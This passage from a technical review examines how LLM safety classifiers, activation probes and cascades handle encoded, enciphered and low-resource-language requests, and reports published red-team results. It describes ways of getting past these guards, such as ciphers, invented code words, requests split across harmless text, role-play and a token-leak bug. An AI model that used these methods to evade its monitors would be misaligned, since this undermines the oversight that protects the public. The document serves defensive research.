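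The method works on texts as short as three tokens, so the filter can also slide a small window along a message to find an encoded passage. Zychlinski and Kainan illustrate this with an example but give no error rates. A short window would probably also flag web addresses and product codes by mistake. *SingGuard-NSFA* includes a harmless question about the delivery of order A7B3D to test for this kind of mistake.

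Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so the basic filter misclassifies them as encoded text. To tell them apart, Zychlinski and Kainan use the tokeniser of GPT-2, an older model trained mainly on English. It splits a Chinese character into several tokens, each decoding to at least one meaningless symbol. The three characters of 你好吗 ("How are you?") become six tokens, so the decoded pieces contain more characters in total than the original, whereas in English the two totals are equal.

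That check wouldn't help a Zulu speaker, because Zulu uses the Latin alphabet. As a hypothetical example, if a tokeniser split "Inja ilele" into four tokens, the text would average 2.5 characters per token, below all of the thresholds. Zychlinski and Kainan tested no low-resource languages, so a developer should test the filter on such languages before using it on a multilingual service.

### Perplexity

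An older kind of filter measures how badly a language model predicts the text. For a text of *t* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*t*) × Σ log *p*(token | all earlier tokens))

The perplexity is 10 if the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, and 200 if it gives every token a probability of one in 200.

*DecipherGuard* includes, for comparison, a perplexity filter that flags any text with a perplexity above 106. The filter caught 28.67% of the disguised harmful requests. Judging by its combined score, it also seems to have flagged about a quarter of the undisguised harmless ones, even though the method sets the threshold to keep false alarms to a level such as 1%.

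Zychlinski and Kainan measured perplexity on their own prompts with three small language models, and the values for plain and encoded text overlapped. A model can predict binary code, for example, fairly well after a few groups of zeros and ones, even though it looks strange to a person. Counting characters per token separated plain from encoded text better, and it adds almost no computation because the application has to tokenise the message anyway.

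Neither filter is designed to catch an attack in fluent language. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records of such attacks at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the attacks succeeded.

### What a flag can and can't tell an application

A filter for unusual text reacts to the encoding, which is the same whether a request is harmful or harmless. Zychlinski and Kainan built their encoded examples from general prompt collections, including one about a video game, so most of the texts the filter correctly flagged were probably harmless. Its accuracy measures how well it recognises encoded text, and its harm gap on such text should be close to zero.

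In the invented application described earlier, 50 of the 10,000 messages received each day are in Base64, and 2 of those 50 are harmful. A filter that catches all 50 and wrongly flags 0.8% of the rest flags about 130 messages, of which only 2 are harmful. Blocking all 130 would be a poor use of an accurate filter, unless the application has no legitimate use for encoded text.

The flag is more useful for deciding which messages need extra work. The application can run the known decoders and give the guard any readable result along with the original. This suits Base64 and the Caesar cipher, which a program can reverse exactly. If no decoder works, the application can send the message to a stronger model, such as GPT-5.2, which rarely confused harmful and harmless encoded requests in BELLS-O.

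Escalation also costs far less than checking every message. In the earlier example of a service with a million messages a day, sending only the encoded ones to GPT-5.2 would cost about $5 a day. False flags on 0.8% of the other messages would raise that to about $14.

The delay also falls mainly on the flagged messages. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), a paper on AI tools for security monitoring, proposes a first stage that cleans up text with fixed rules and no language model. In its tests of a system with three model checks in a row, a message took about half a second if the first check blocked it and 10 to 15 seconds if it went through all three.

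The instructions for the later checks also matter. In the same tests, a model by itself caught 13.3% of Base64 attacks, and detection rose to 100% after the developers added a check whose instructions mention encoded content. But the harmless examples were ordinary lines from server logs, so the tests don't show whether the check could recognise a harmless Base64 message. A stronger model should be instructed to decode the text and judge its meaning, or it may repeat the filter's verdict while costing more to run.

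The application can also ask the user to send the message again in plain text. This takes an honest user a few seconds, and the guard can judge the new version normally. This request makes little sense when a programmer wants help with a Base64 string, and it would be unfair to ask a Zulu speaker to write in English. In those cases, the application has to decode or translate the message itself, or pass it to a model that can read it.

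## Classifiers that read a larger model's internal representations

A probe is a tiny classifier that classifies requests from the main model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token. It uses the main model's own interpretation of a request, whereas a normalisation layer decodes or translates the request separately for the guard. If the main model can interpret a request in Zulu or Base64, its activations may carry the meaning, so a probe could catch a request that a small guard can't decode.

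A probe's failures should also be less dangerous than those of a guard that reads text. The probe should fail mainly when the main model can't understand the message either, in which case the attacker gets a useless answer.

A probe adds very little computation because the main model has to process the message anyway. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) estimates that a probe needs roughly a millionth of the computation of a separate language model.

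### How OmniGuard chooses a layer

A probe that works across languages needs a layer where a sentence and its translation produce similar activations. In *OMNIGUARD* (presented at EMNLP 2025 as *MULTIGUARD*), Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) looked for such a layer in Llama 3.3 70B.

They ran English sentences through the model, along with the same sentences in 52 other languages and 20 ciphers and encodings. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens in a sentence and calculated a universality score:

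U-Score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ cos(*e*ᵢ, *l*ᵢ) − (1/(*N*(*N* − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(*e*ᵢ, *l*ⱼ)

Here *N* is the number of sentences, and *e*ᵢ and *l*ᵢ are the averaged activations for sentence *i* in English and in the other language. Cosine similarity (cos) is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The first term is the average similarity between a sentence and its own translation, and the second is the average similarity between a sentence and the translations of other sentences.

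In an invented example, "The dog is asleep" and "The shop is closed" have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with their own Zulu translations, and 0.4 and 0.3 with each other's. The U-Score is the average of the first pair minus the average of the second, or 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.50. Without the subtraction, a layer that represents all sentences similarly would get a high score even if its representations didn't reflect their meaning.

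For natural languages, the score peaked at layer 57 of 81. It was much lower for ciphers, which suggests that the model often failed to connect an encoded sentence with its English original.

Verma and colleagues then took 2,800 labelled English examples, half harmful and half harmless, and translated or encoded them. Without changing Llama itself, they trained a small neural network on its layer-57 activations for 29 natural languages and 8 ciphers, and kept the other languages and ciphers for testing. Because they encoded the harmless examples too, encoding alone did not indicate harm in the training data.

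### What OmniGuard scored

The table gives accuracy by type of language. AegisGuard Defensive is the stricter of two older NVIDIA guards.

| Guard | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| AegisGuard Defensive | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 82.2% | 75.8% | 24.7% |

OmniGuard lost less than 3 points between high-resource and low-resource languages, while PolyGuard lost 15. This is the best evidence that the chosen layer helps a classifier work across languages. Accuracy on four toxicity benchmarks also depended on the layer. It was 73.4% with layer 57, 68.3% with layer 75 and 59.1% with the last layer.

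The cipher result is harder to interpret. Fourteen of the 20 ciphers are Caesar shifts, and the training data included six of them. Verma and colleagues also asked Llama to classify the sentiment of encoded sentences. OmniGuard detected harm fairly accurately even in some ciphers where Llama's sentiment accuracy was near chance. The probe may have detected some meaning that Llama couldn't use, or it may have reacted to surface features, as Zhang and colleagues concluded about their own probe on a Caesar shift.

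A version of OmniGuard for images, built on the 7B model Molmo, caught at least 98.8% of harmful prompts when the images rotated, mirrored or otherwise disguised the text. It caught only 0.4% when the text was in Base64, which Molmo can't read.

### The 11.57-point gain

Verma and colleagues report that OmniGuard improved accuracy by 11.57 points over the strongest baseline. This figure matches its average lead over PolyGuard on all 13 text benchmarks. But AegisGuard Defensive averaged higher than PolyGuard, only about 5 points below OmniGuard.

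A larger problem is that nine of the 13 benchmarks seem to contain almost no harmless prompts. Another baseline, a classifier from HarmBench, scored close to zero on those nine and between 39% and 50% on the other four. A classifier that flagged almost nothing would get these scores if only the four contained harmless prompts. The table shows the average published scores for each group of benchmarks and an estimate of what a rule that flags every prompt would score.

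| System | Nine harmful-only benchmarks | Four mixed benchmarks | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 90.9% | 73.4% | 85.5% |
| AegisGuard Defensive | 86.0% | 67.8% | 80.4% |
| PolyGuard | 73.4% | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| Flagging everything | 100% | about 53% | about 85.5% |

Flagging every message would therefore match OmniGuard's overall average. OmniGuard does much better than flagging everything on the four mixed benchmarks, so it can tell harmful text from harmless text, but PolyGuard does slightly better than OmniGuard on all four. OmniGuard's whole lead over PolyGuard comes from benchmarks where false alarms can't lower the score.

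When half the items in a test are harmless, accuracy also gives the harm gap:

harm gap = 2 × accuracy − 1

OmniGuard's accuracy was about 76% on the two mixed English benchmarks that Verma and colleagues translated and encoded, so its harm gap was only about +0.52. These benchmarks test for toxic language, which isn't quite the same as harmful requests.

### Where the 120-fold speed-up comes from

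On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, OmniGuard took an average of 0.04 seconds. DuoGuard, the next fastest guard, took 4.85 seconds, about 120 times as long, and Llama Guard 3 took 87 seconds.

OmniGuard's time covers only the small classifier, because the comparison assumes that Llama 3.3 70B is already processing the prompt to answer it. An application that uses Llama as its main model gets the full time saving, but one that uses a different model would have to run most of a 70-billion-parameter model just to obtain the activations, which would probably take longer than running an ordinary guard.

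### Does the meaning survive in low-resource languages?

Probes may help where the main model's safety training fails. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but 43.9% in low-resource ones. A simple score computed from the activations still separated harmful from harmless requests well in most of the low-resource languages.

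The scores were lower in those languages, so a threshold chosen on English and other major languages could miss harmful requests that the score still ranked correctly. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the target language were often enough to improve the threshold. Aziz and colleagues' simple classifiers did about as well as OmniGuard or better when trained on the same data.

They also used the classifier to change the main model's behaviour. When it flagged a request, they shifted the model's activations in the direction associated with harm, which made a refusal more likely. Otherwise, they removed that direction from the activations. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, this raised the average gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 points to 54.5.

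In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) question whether the meaning survives. They argue that the harmless prompts in such tests are too easy to tell from the harmful ones, because they differ in style as well as meaning. They trained probes in English and tested them on machine translations, first with ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts and then with prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless requests worded like harmful ones.

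The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Language | AUROC, ordinary harmless prompts | AUROC, harmful-sounding harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
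| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The probe seems to work in every language with ordinary harmless prompts, but in Amharic it is barely better than guessing with harmful-sounding ones. The pattern was the same in a second model, Aya Expanse 8B.

Bad translations could cause some of the drop, since a translator can easily lose the small difference between a harmful request and a harmless one that resembles it. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. The Telugu and Vietnamese translations scored almost the same, but the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. The score is based on overlapping characters, so a translation could still score well if the request's meaning had changed.

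The two studies may describe different degrees of the same problem. *Minionese* (2026) distinguishes languages in which a model represents harm too weakly from those in which it represents harm but doesn't refuse. A probe can help in the second case, but to tell which case applies, a developer needs harmless requests that sound harmful in each language.

### Sixteen languages, each with its own probe

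Training a separate probe for each language avoids relying on transfer from English. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues tried this in 16 non-English languages in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (EACL 2026). For each language, they used 200 labelled prompts to find the direction in each layer's activations that best separated safe from unsafe. They then used another 100 prompts to choose the best layer and trained a linear classifier on that layer.

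With Llama 3.2 3B, the F1 scores ranged from 0.75 in Arabic to 0.84 in German and averaged about 0.80, which is useful for so few examples and such a small model. If about half the test prompts were unsafe, a classifier that flagged every prompt would score 0.67. BGE-base, an encoder built for English, scored 0.66 in Hindi, so a score in that range needn't reflect any understanding of the language.

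The "single direction" in the title is a separate one for each language, so the result doesn't show that all 16 languages share a safety direction. None of the 16 is as poorly resourced as Zulu or Amharic. Earlier research also has little coverage of low-resource languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal* (2025) found that the directions associated with refusal are roughly parallel across languages, but *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) notes that only one of the 14 languages in that study, Yoruba, is truly low-resource.

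Ermellino and colleagues compared their probes with open guards only in English. The probes outperformed the guards on every task but, unlike the guards, had been trained on 500 examples from each test domain.

They also tested whether the direction causes the model's safety judgements. When they shifted the activations of unsafe prompts away from the "unsafe" direction, the probe relabelled almost all of them as safe. But the probe's score depends directly on that direction, so a large enough shift has to change the label. The test doesn't show whether the main model would have answered differently.

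### Probes under five ciphers

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test on ciphers, though its main aim was to reduce false alarms caused by single words, such as the name of a virus in a question about a novel. Its probe averages scores over windows of 16 tokens and, during training, classifies each exchange by the average of the eight highest windows, so one alarming word has less influence. In the paper's tests, this caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than an earlier probe when both had a false-positive rate of 1%.

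For the cipher test, they trained probes on ordinary text with Llama 3.1 8B as the main model, then applied them without retraining to requests in five character-level ciphers that rarely appear in training data. They did this with both the original model and copies fine-tuned to read and write each cipher.

| Main model | Text | AUROC of the new probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | Plain | 99.9% |
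| Original Llama 3.1 8B | Five ciphers | 61–64% |
| Copies fine-tuned on each cipher | Five ciphers | 97–99% |

Three other kinds of probe showed the same jump. For each cipher, the probe and the requests stayed the same and only the main model changed, so the improvement must come from the fine-tuning. Once the model had learned a cipher, its activations for encoded requests were similar enough to those for plain text that an ordinary probe could use them.

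This supports the idea that a probe inherits the main model's understanding, but it doesn't show that probes detect ciphers in general, because He and colleagues taught the model each cipher. A model that has learned Base64 from scattered examples on the web may represent it less clearly.

AUROC also measures only how well a probe ranks requests. Fine-tuning could have moved all the scores up or down without changing the AUROC, as a change of language did for Aziz and colleagues. The old threshold would then give too many misses or false alarms.

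The near-perfect score on plain text suggests the harmless examples were fairly easy. He et al. tested their probe on two biology test sets, one with harmless examples from everyday chats and another made up entirely of conversations about biology. The probe scored 96% on the first and 68% on the second, on a version of AUROC that counts only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

### When a small developer can use a probe

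To use a probe, the developer has to run the main model on hardware it controls, with software that gives access to the activations. Companies that sell access to closed models usually return only text, so their customers can't add a probe. A customer could run an open model alongside the closed one to supply activations, but would lose the cost saving. The open model might also fail to understand a request that the closed one can answer, which is the problem a probe is meant to avoid.

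Each main model needs its own probe, because layer 57 of one model has no fixed relation to layer 57 of another. Refitting takes few labelled examples. OmniGuard started from 2,800, and Ermellino and colleagues used a few hundred. The results of He and colleagues suggest that a probe may still work after the main model is lightly fine-tuned, but the developer should still check the threshold.

A probe can also miss a request if it reads the activations before the main model has decoded the text. OmniGuard reads them before the main model has written anything, but a model that decodes a cipher by writing out a few letters at a time may not represent the meaning until partway through its reasoning or reply. The developer can instead run a probe on each new token, which the one from He and colleagues is designed for, and stop the reply if the score rises. That test didn't separately measure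 cases in which the model decodes a request in its reasoning.

Probes need labelled examples chosen as carefully as those for any other guard. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes with more than 98% accuracy on familiar kinds of data lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on unfamiliar kinds. A developer therefore needs new harmful requests, and harmless ones that resemble them, in every language the application serves.

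How much protection a probe adds depends on which inputs the main model can understand. A probe would add little protection against Base64 for Llama 3.1 8B, because the model can't decode it. Probes are more realistic for low-resource languages, which small models often understand well enough to answer. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B refused only 32.5% of harmful requests in those languages, so even an imperfect probe could stop many harmful answers, provided it doesn't also block too many ordinary users.

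## How frontier developers train classifiers against obfuscation

A company that runs its own main model can read the model's activations, fine-tune a smaller model from the same family as a guard, and stop a reply partway through. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two generations of such classifiers.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the earlier generation of classifiers, which they designed to stop universal jailbreaks. These attack strategies get detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a field. The team focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because a novice would need reliable help with many separate steps to build one.

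### From written rules to trained classifiers

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not acquiring restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues turned the rules into classifiers in five steps:

1. A language model without refusal training wrote requests covering every category, then harmful and harmless replies to them.
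2. The team transformed these examples in ways that keep their meaning, including translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination.
3. A language model received descriptions of known jailbreaks and generated new attacks, some of them long or spread over several messages.
4. The team added a large pool of harmless requests and replies, which outside contractors supplied.
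5. The team fine-tuned two language models on this data. The input classifier judges the request, and the output classifier judges the reply.

The training data included both harmful and harmless transformed examples, so a translation wasn't in itself a sign of harm. In Karne's experiments with indirect wording, leaving out the harmless examples caused many false alarms. Sharma and colleagues also found that listing the permitted categories was essential for limiting false alarms.

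In one deliberate exception, the input classifier also learns to block some requests because of their form, whatever their subject. These are requests that try to set up coded communication, or that ask for a reply nobody could understand without seeing the request.

The output classifier gives a score after every token, estimating whether the complete reply will turn out to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the reply. It can't take back that decision, so the highest score so far matters more than the latest one. The training formula moves gradually from one to the other:

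*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) × *s*ₜ + ω × max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the classifier's own probability of harm at token *t*, *p*ₜ is the probability used for training, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. As ω rises, *p*ₜ shifts from the token's own score to the highest score so far. If three tokens score 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, *p* at the third token is 0.2 at the start of training and 0.7 near the end. Starting with each token's own score keeps early training stable. The later shift to the maximum teaches the classifier that even a brief false alarm counts in full, as it will in use.

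### The automated test

For their main automated test, Sharma and colleagues wrote a constitution about chemical weapons and fine-tuned both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%.

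Sharma and colleagues removed every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without refusal training, so any prompt blocked in their test was one that a capable model could have understood and answered. Many cipher tests do not meet this requirement.

The attacks were also partly new to the classifiers. Anthropic says the test used 10,000 generated prompts. Sharma and colleagues report the result for held-out attempts and describe a held-out set of 5,681 attempts, built from techniques and transformations they had kept out of the training data.

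The 4.4% figure covers rewordings and many other kinds of jailbreak as well as ciphers and translations, so it is not a miss rate for encoded text alone. Sharma and colleagues also set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many of their test jailbreaks as possible within set limits on false alarms, so the result may be slightly better than it would be on new attacks.

Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points across 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, which is not a statistically significant increase. Harmless encoded text was not tested separately. Encoded text was probably rare in the sample, so a classifier could block all of it and barely change the refusal rate. The increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry, the subject these classifiers were built to screen.

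Sharma and colleagues also compared the trained classifiers with a generalist supervisor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they gave instructions for judging harm. One version let the model reason, and another gave it 32 examples. The classifiers, built on the smaller Haiku, stopped more attacks, caused fewer extra refusals and cost less to run than any of these versions. This supports the view of Mariaccia and colleagues that a general language model with specialised training makes a good supervisor, but gives weaker support for using a general model with instructions alone.

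In further experiments that varied one factor at a time, the classifiers generally caught more attacks when they were larger or were trained on more data or more kinds of transformation. Larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks.

### Attacks by people

Before the automated test, Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype and offered rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. No submission got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

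The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is weak evidence that it could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Participants tried encodings, but the most successful reports mostly relied on rewording questions to sound harmless or on producing very long answers that scored well with the automatic grader.

One attack appeared to succeed because of a software error. The system sometimes sent users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply, so correct detection did not always stop the output immediately.

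Anthropic held a public challenge with eight questions in February 2025. Over seven days, 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts. Nobody completed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Participants used ciphers and encodings to get past the output classifier, and these were among the most successful methods. Role-play, replacing harmful words with innocent ones, and prompt injection also worked. Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, and because the company didn't update the classifiers during the week.

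Encodings therefore got past a system that its developers had trained on transformed text. The output classifier was at a particular disadvantage because it read the reply without the request.

### Why judging replies alone failed

If a user asks the main model to call a dog "the kettle" and sleeping "boiling", the model can write "The kettle is boiling" to mean "The dog is asleep". No classifier, however capable, can work out that meaning from the reply alone.

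A code that the user has just invented differs from Base64, which anyone can decode without seeing the request. More training on encodings would help an output classifier with Base64 but not with the invented code.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two general weaknesses when they retested the 2025 design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Attackers could spread a harmful request across a longer, innocent-looking text so the input classifier missed it. They could also have the main model disguise its reply.

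These methods also make the main model less capable, because it has to do extra work while it answers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with the first attack and to 32.3% with the second. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the second attack removed most of the model's ability to answer the questions. The large difference between the two worried the researchers, since an attacker might find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

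Their remedy is an exchange classifier. It first classifies the request, then checks the reply along with the request, in batches of tokens, as the main model writes it. In the kettle example, it receives both the code and the coded sentence. It can also catch a request split into scattered pieces once the main model starts to put them together.

Cunningham and colleagues made the exchange classifier without special training, by letting their ordinary input classifier continue from the prompt into the reply. It needed 50% more compute than the 2025 design, which used a smaller model to check the output.

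The exchange system had serious breaches at less than half the rate of the older one, but the classifier that judged its replies was larger and also had more information. The experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the extra information.

### How the cascade cuts the cost

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a classifier that needs a lot of computing power on all of them is wasteful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore first run a classifier that needs less. It checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the second classifier, which decides whether to block them. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without users noticing, because it triggers another check rather than a refusal.

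The average cost of such a cascade is:

cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

The average compute is *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the compute used by the first and second classifiers and *e* is the share of traffic that reaches the second. Their first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second, which received about 10% of traffic. If *c*₂ is 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, and the first classifier accounts for about 77% of it.

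To reduce compute further, Cunningham and colleagues' final version replaced the first-stage classifier with a linear probe on the main model's activations, which adds almost no compute. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second-stage classifier, so the system used about 5.5% of the compute needed to run that classifier on all traffic, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure.

A cascade has a drawback that matters for encoded text. It catches a harmful request only if both parts work:

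P(caught) = P(cheap classifier flags) × P(expensive classifier confirms, given a flag)

If the lightweight first classifier misses 95% of requests in some cipher, the cascade can catch at most 5% of them, even if the larger second classifier decodes the cipher perfectly.

### Training a probe for conversations in progress

The probe has to score the exchange while the main model is still writing, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two conversations start with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that paragraph, because one of the two examples containing it is labelled harmful.

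Cunningham and colleagues avoided this with two changes. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, the same window size that He and colleagues used, so that a single odd token couldn't trigger an alarm. They also weighted each position in the training by how harmful it looked to the probe:

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ)

Here *z*ₜ is the averaged score at position *t*, and the weights for one exchange add up to 1. With invented scores of −2, −1 and 3 at three positions, the last position gets about 98% of the weight. Training therefore barely penalises the probe for scoring the harmless opening as harmless, but heavily penalises a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation.

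They tested the result on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) whose exchanges they had not used in training. The best probe used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, whereas OmniGuard uses one layer of its main model. About 1.4% of attacks got past the probe, slightly more than got past a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe wrongly flagged more harmless scientific requests.

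The probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, exchanges that the probe flags get a combined score:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues tested only topics related to weapons and combined the results for all kinds of attack. The probe's success is therefore encouraging for encoded text, but it doesn't show how well the probe works on any particular cipher.

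### What the red-teaming found

Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design and compared it with three newer systems. They counted an attack as a serious breach if it got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost | Serious breaches | Breaches per thousand queries | Real traffic refused |
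|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Exchange cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The cost figures are the most convincing. The final system cost 3.5% as much as the rebuilt 2025 design, and Anthropic estimates that it costs about 1% as much to run as Claude Opus 4. Some of the savings came from newer models and more efficient software, but the last eightfold reduction matches what the cascade formula predicts for the probe.

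The breach rates are based on very few cases. If the 2025 design and the exchange classifier were equally hard to break, a result at least as favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about one time in four. For the final system, the chance is about one in seven. The campaigns also used different main models, and the researchers changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions between campaigns.

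The number of universal jailbreaks found, and the time they took, give a little more evidence of progress. Against the 2025 design, red-teamers found four that got answers to all eight questions at half detail, after an average of 27 hours each. They found one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours, and none against the final system in about 1,700 hours. But expert attackers outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the exchange cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so finding none in a reward programme doesn't mean that nobody can break the system.

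Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 0.38% was a rise in refusals, measured on a small sample with classifiers for a different set of harms. The older design refused 0.073% of real traffic when Cunningham and colleagues ran it, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. Both systems without the probe refused less than the final system.

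In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) sent 46,956 requests with fixed disguises, including encodings and role-play, to each of two Anthropic models. Only 0.17% succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. These rates are for the whole system, not the classifiers alone.

### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar cascade. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. For those conversations, a larger model reasons about the reply and blocks it if it breaks the rules for that subject. OpenAI calls this larger model "similar to gpt-oss-safeguard", its open guard model.

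OpenAI also uses classifiers that read the main model's activations. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company added these for cybersecurity with GPT-5.6, alongside refusal training and later checks for misuse. In higher-risk uses, an activation classifier can pause a reply while another check decides whether the content is harmful. If it isn't, the reply continues.

The fast classifier detects whether text is about a particular subject, whereas Anthropic's detects whether it is harmful. A subject is probably easier to recognise than harmful intent, but the classifier still has to recover it from the enciphered text. Classifiers that read the main model's activations may be able to do this when that model can interpret the cipher. He and colleagues found this for probes on a model that had learned a cipher.

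OpenAI says much less about how it prepares these classifiers for encoded or translated text. It describes the test examples for its misuse monitor as difficult cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigations team and synthetic examples, without mentioning encodings or languages other than English. The fixed set of jailbreak prompts in the system card tests the main model without the classifiers, so a good score there doesn't show how well the classifiers handle such text.

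The safety organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with safeguards in place. The system refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and 4.7% of harmless ones, for a harm gap of +0.78. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and 1%, for a gap of +0.65. The newer system separated the two kinds of request better, though it also refused more harmless ones. SecureBio counted replies that didn't really answer the question as refusals. The score covers the main model and its safeguards together.

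OpenAI also reports extensive red-teaming of the whole system. Four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even though they could see which stage had blocked each request. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks for cybersecurity, which it then worked to block.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts red-teamers used in six new biology tasks, but it doesn't say how many of those prompts were disguised. It keeps a fuller report on the safeguards private, partly because the details could help attackers.

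Later models aren't always harder to jailbreak. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted how both models refuse high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks declined.

### Open guards and frontier classifiers compared

The table compares typical open guards with Anthropic's classifiers, about which more is public than about OpenAI's.

| Aspect | Open guards | Anthropic's classifiers | Basis for the comparison |
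|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Mostly plain text, with translations or altered spelling in some | Harmful and harmless examples, many of them translated or disguised | Developers' descriptions |
| Text judged | The request or the reply, sometimes together | The request and reply together, as the main model writes | Developers' descriptions |
| Size | Mostly 0.5 to 12 billion parameters | Built on Claude Haiku, whose size Anthropic doesn't publish | Partly inferred |
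| Computing cost | One run of a separate model per check | About 1% of the main model's cost | Measured separately, on different systems |
| Harms covered | Many, from violence to privacy | A few kinds of weapon | Developers' descriptions |
| Requests in ciphers | Almost none caught by Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard | Included in tests, but combined with other attacks | No shared test |

Anthropic's classifiers probably read ciphers better than Llama Guard 3. They come from more capable models and were trained on many transformations, and Sharma and colleagues found that both model size and variety in the training data helped. GPT-5.2's results in BELLS-O also suggest that capable general models can read encoded text. But this is an inference, because nobody has run both kinds of classifier on the same encoded requests.

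It is less clear whether the frontier classifiers let harmless encoded text through. Anthropic trains them to block some coded communication and measures refusal rates on ordinary traffic. The closest thing to outside evidence is the set of exchanges that Anthropic's classifiers stopped during BELLS-O, but these don't give a false-positive rate.

The refusal rates are also low largely because the classifiers cover a narrow range of harms. If one conversation in a thousand were a harmless question about dangerous chemicals or germs, a classifier that wrongly blocked half of those and nothing else would have an overall refusal rate of 0.05%, the same as Anthropic's final system. A guard that also has to judge insults, fraud and medical advice faces borderline cases far more often, so its higher false-positive rate needn't mean it is a worse classifier.

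Sharma and colleagues measured the benefit of model size within one family of Claude models. Outside that family the benefit is inferred, though the small HiveTraceGuard-Pro's trade-off between misses and false alarms fits the same pattern. No experiment has trained a small open guard on Anthropic's data, so we can't tell how much of the gap better data alone would close.

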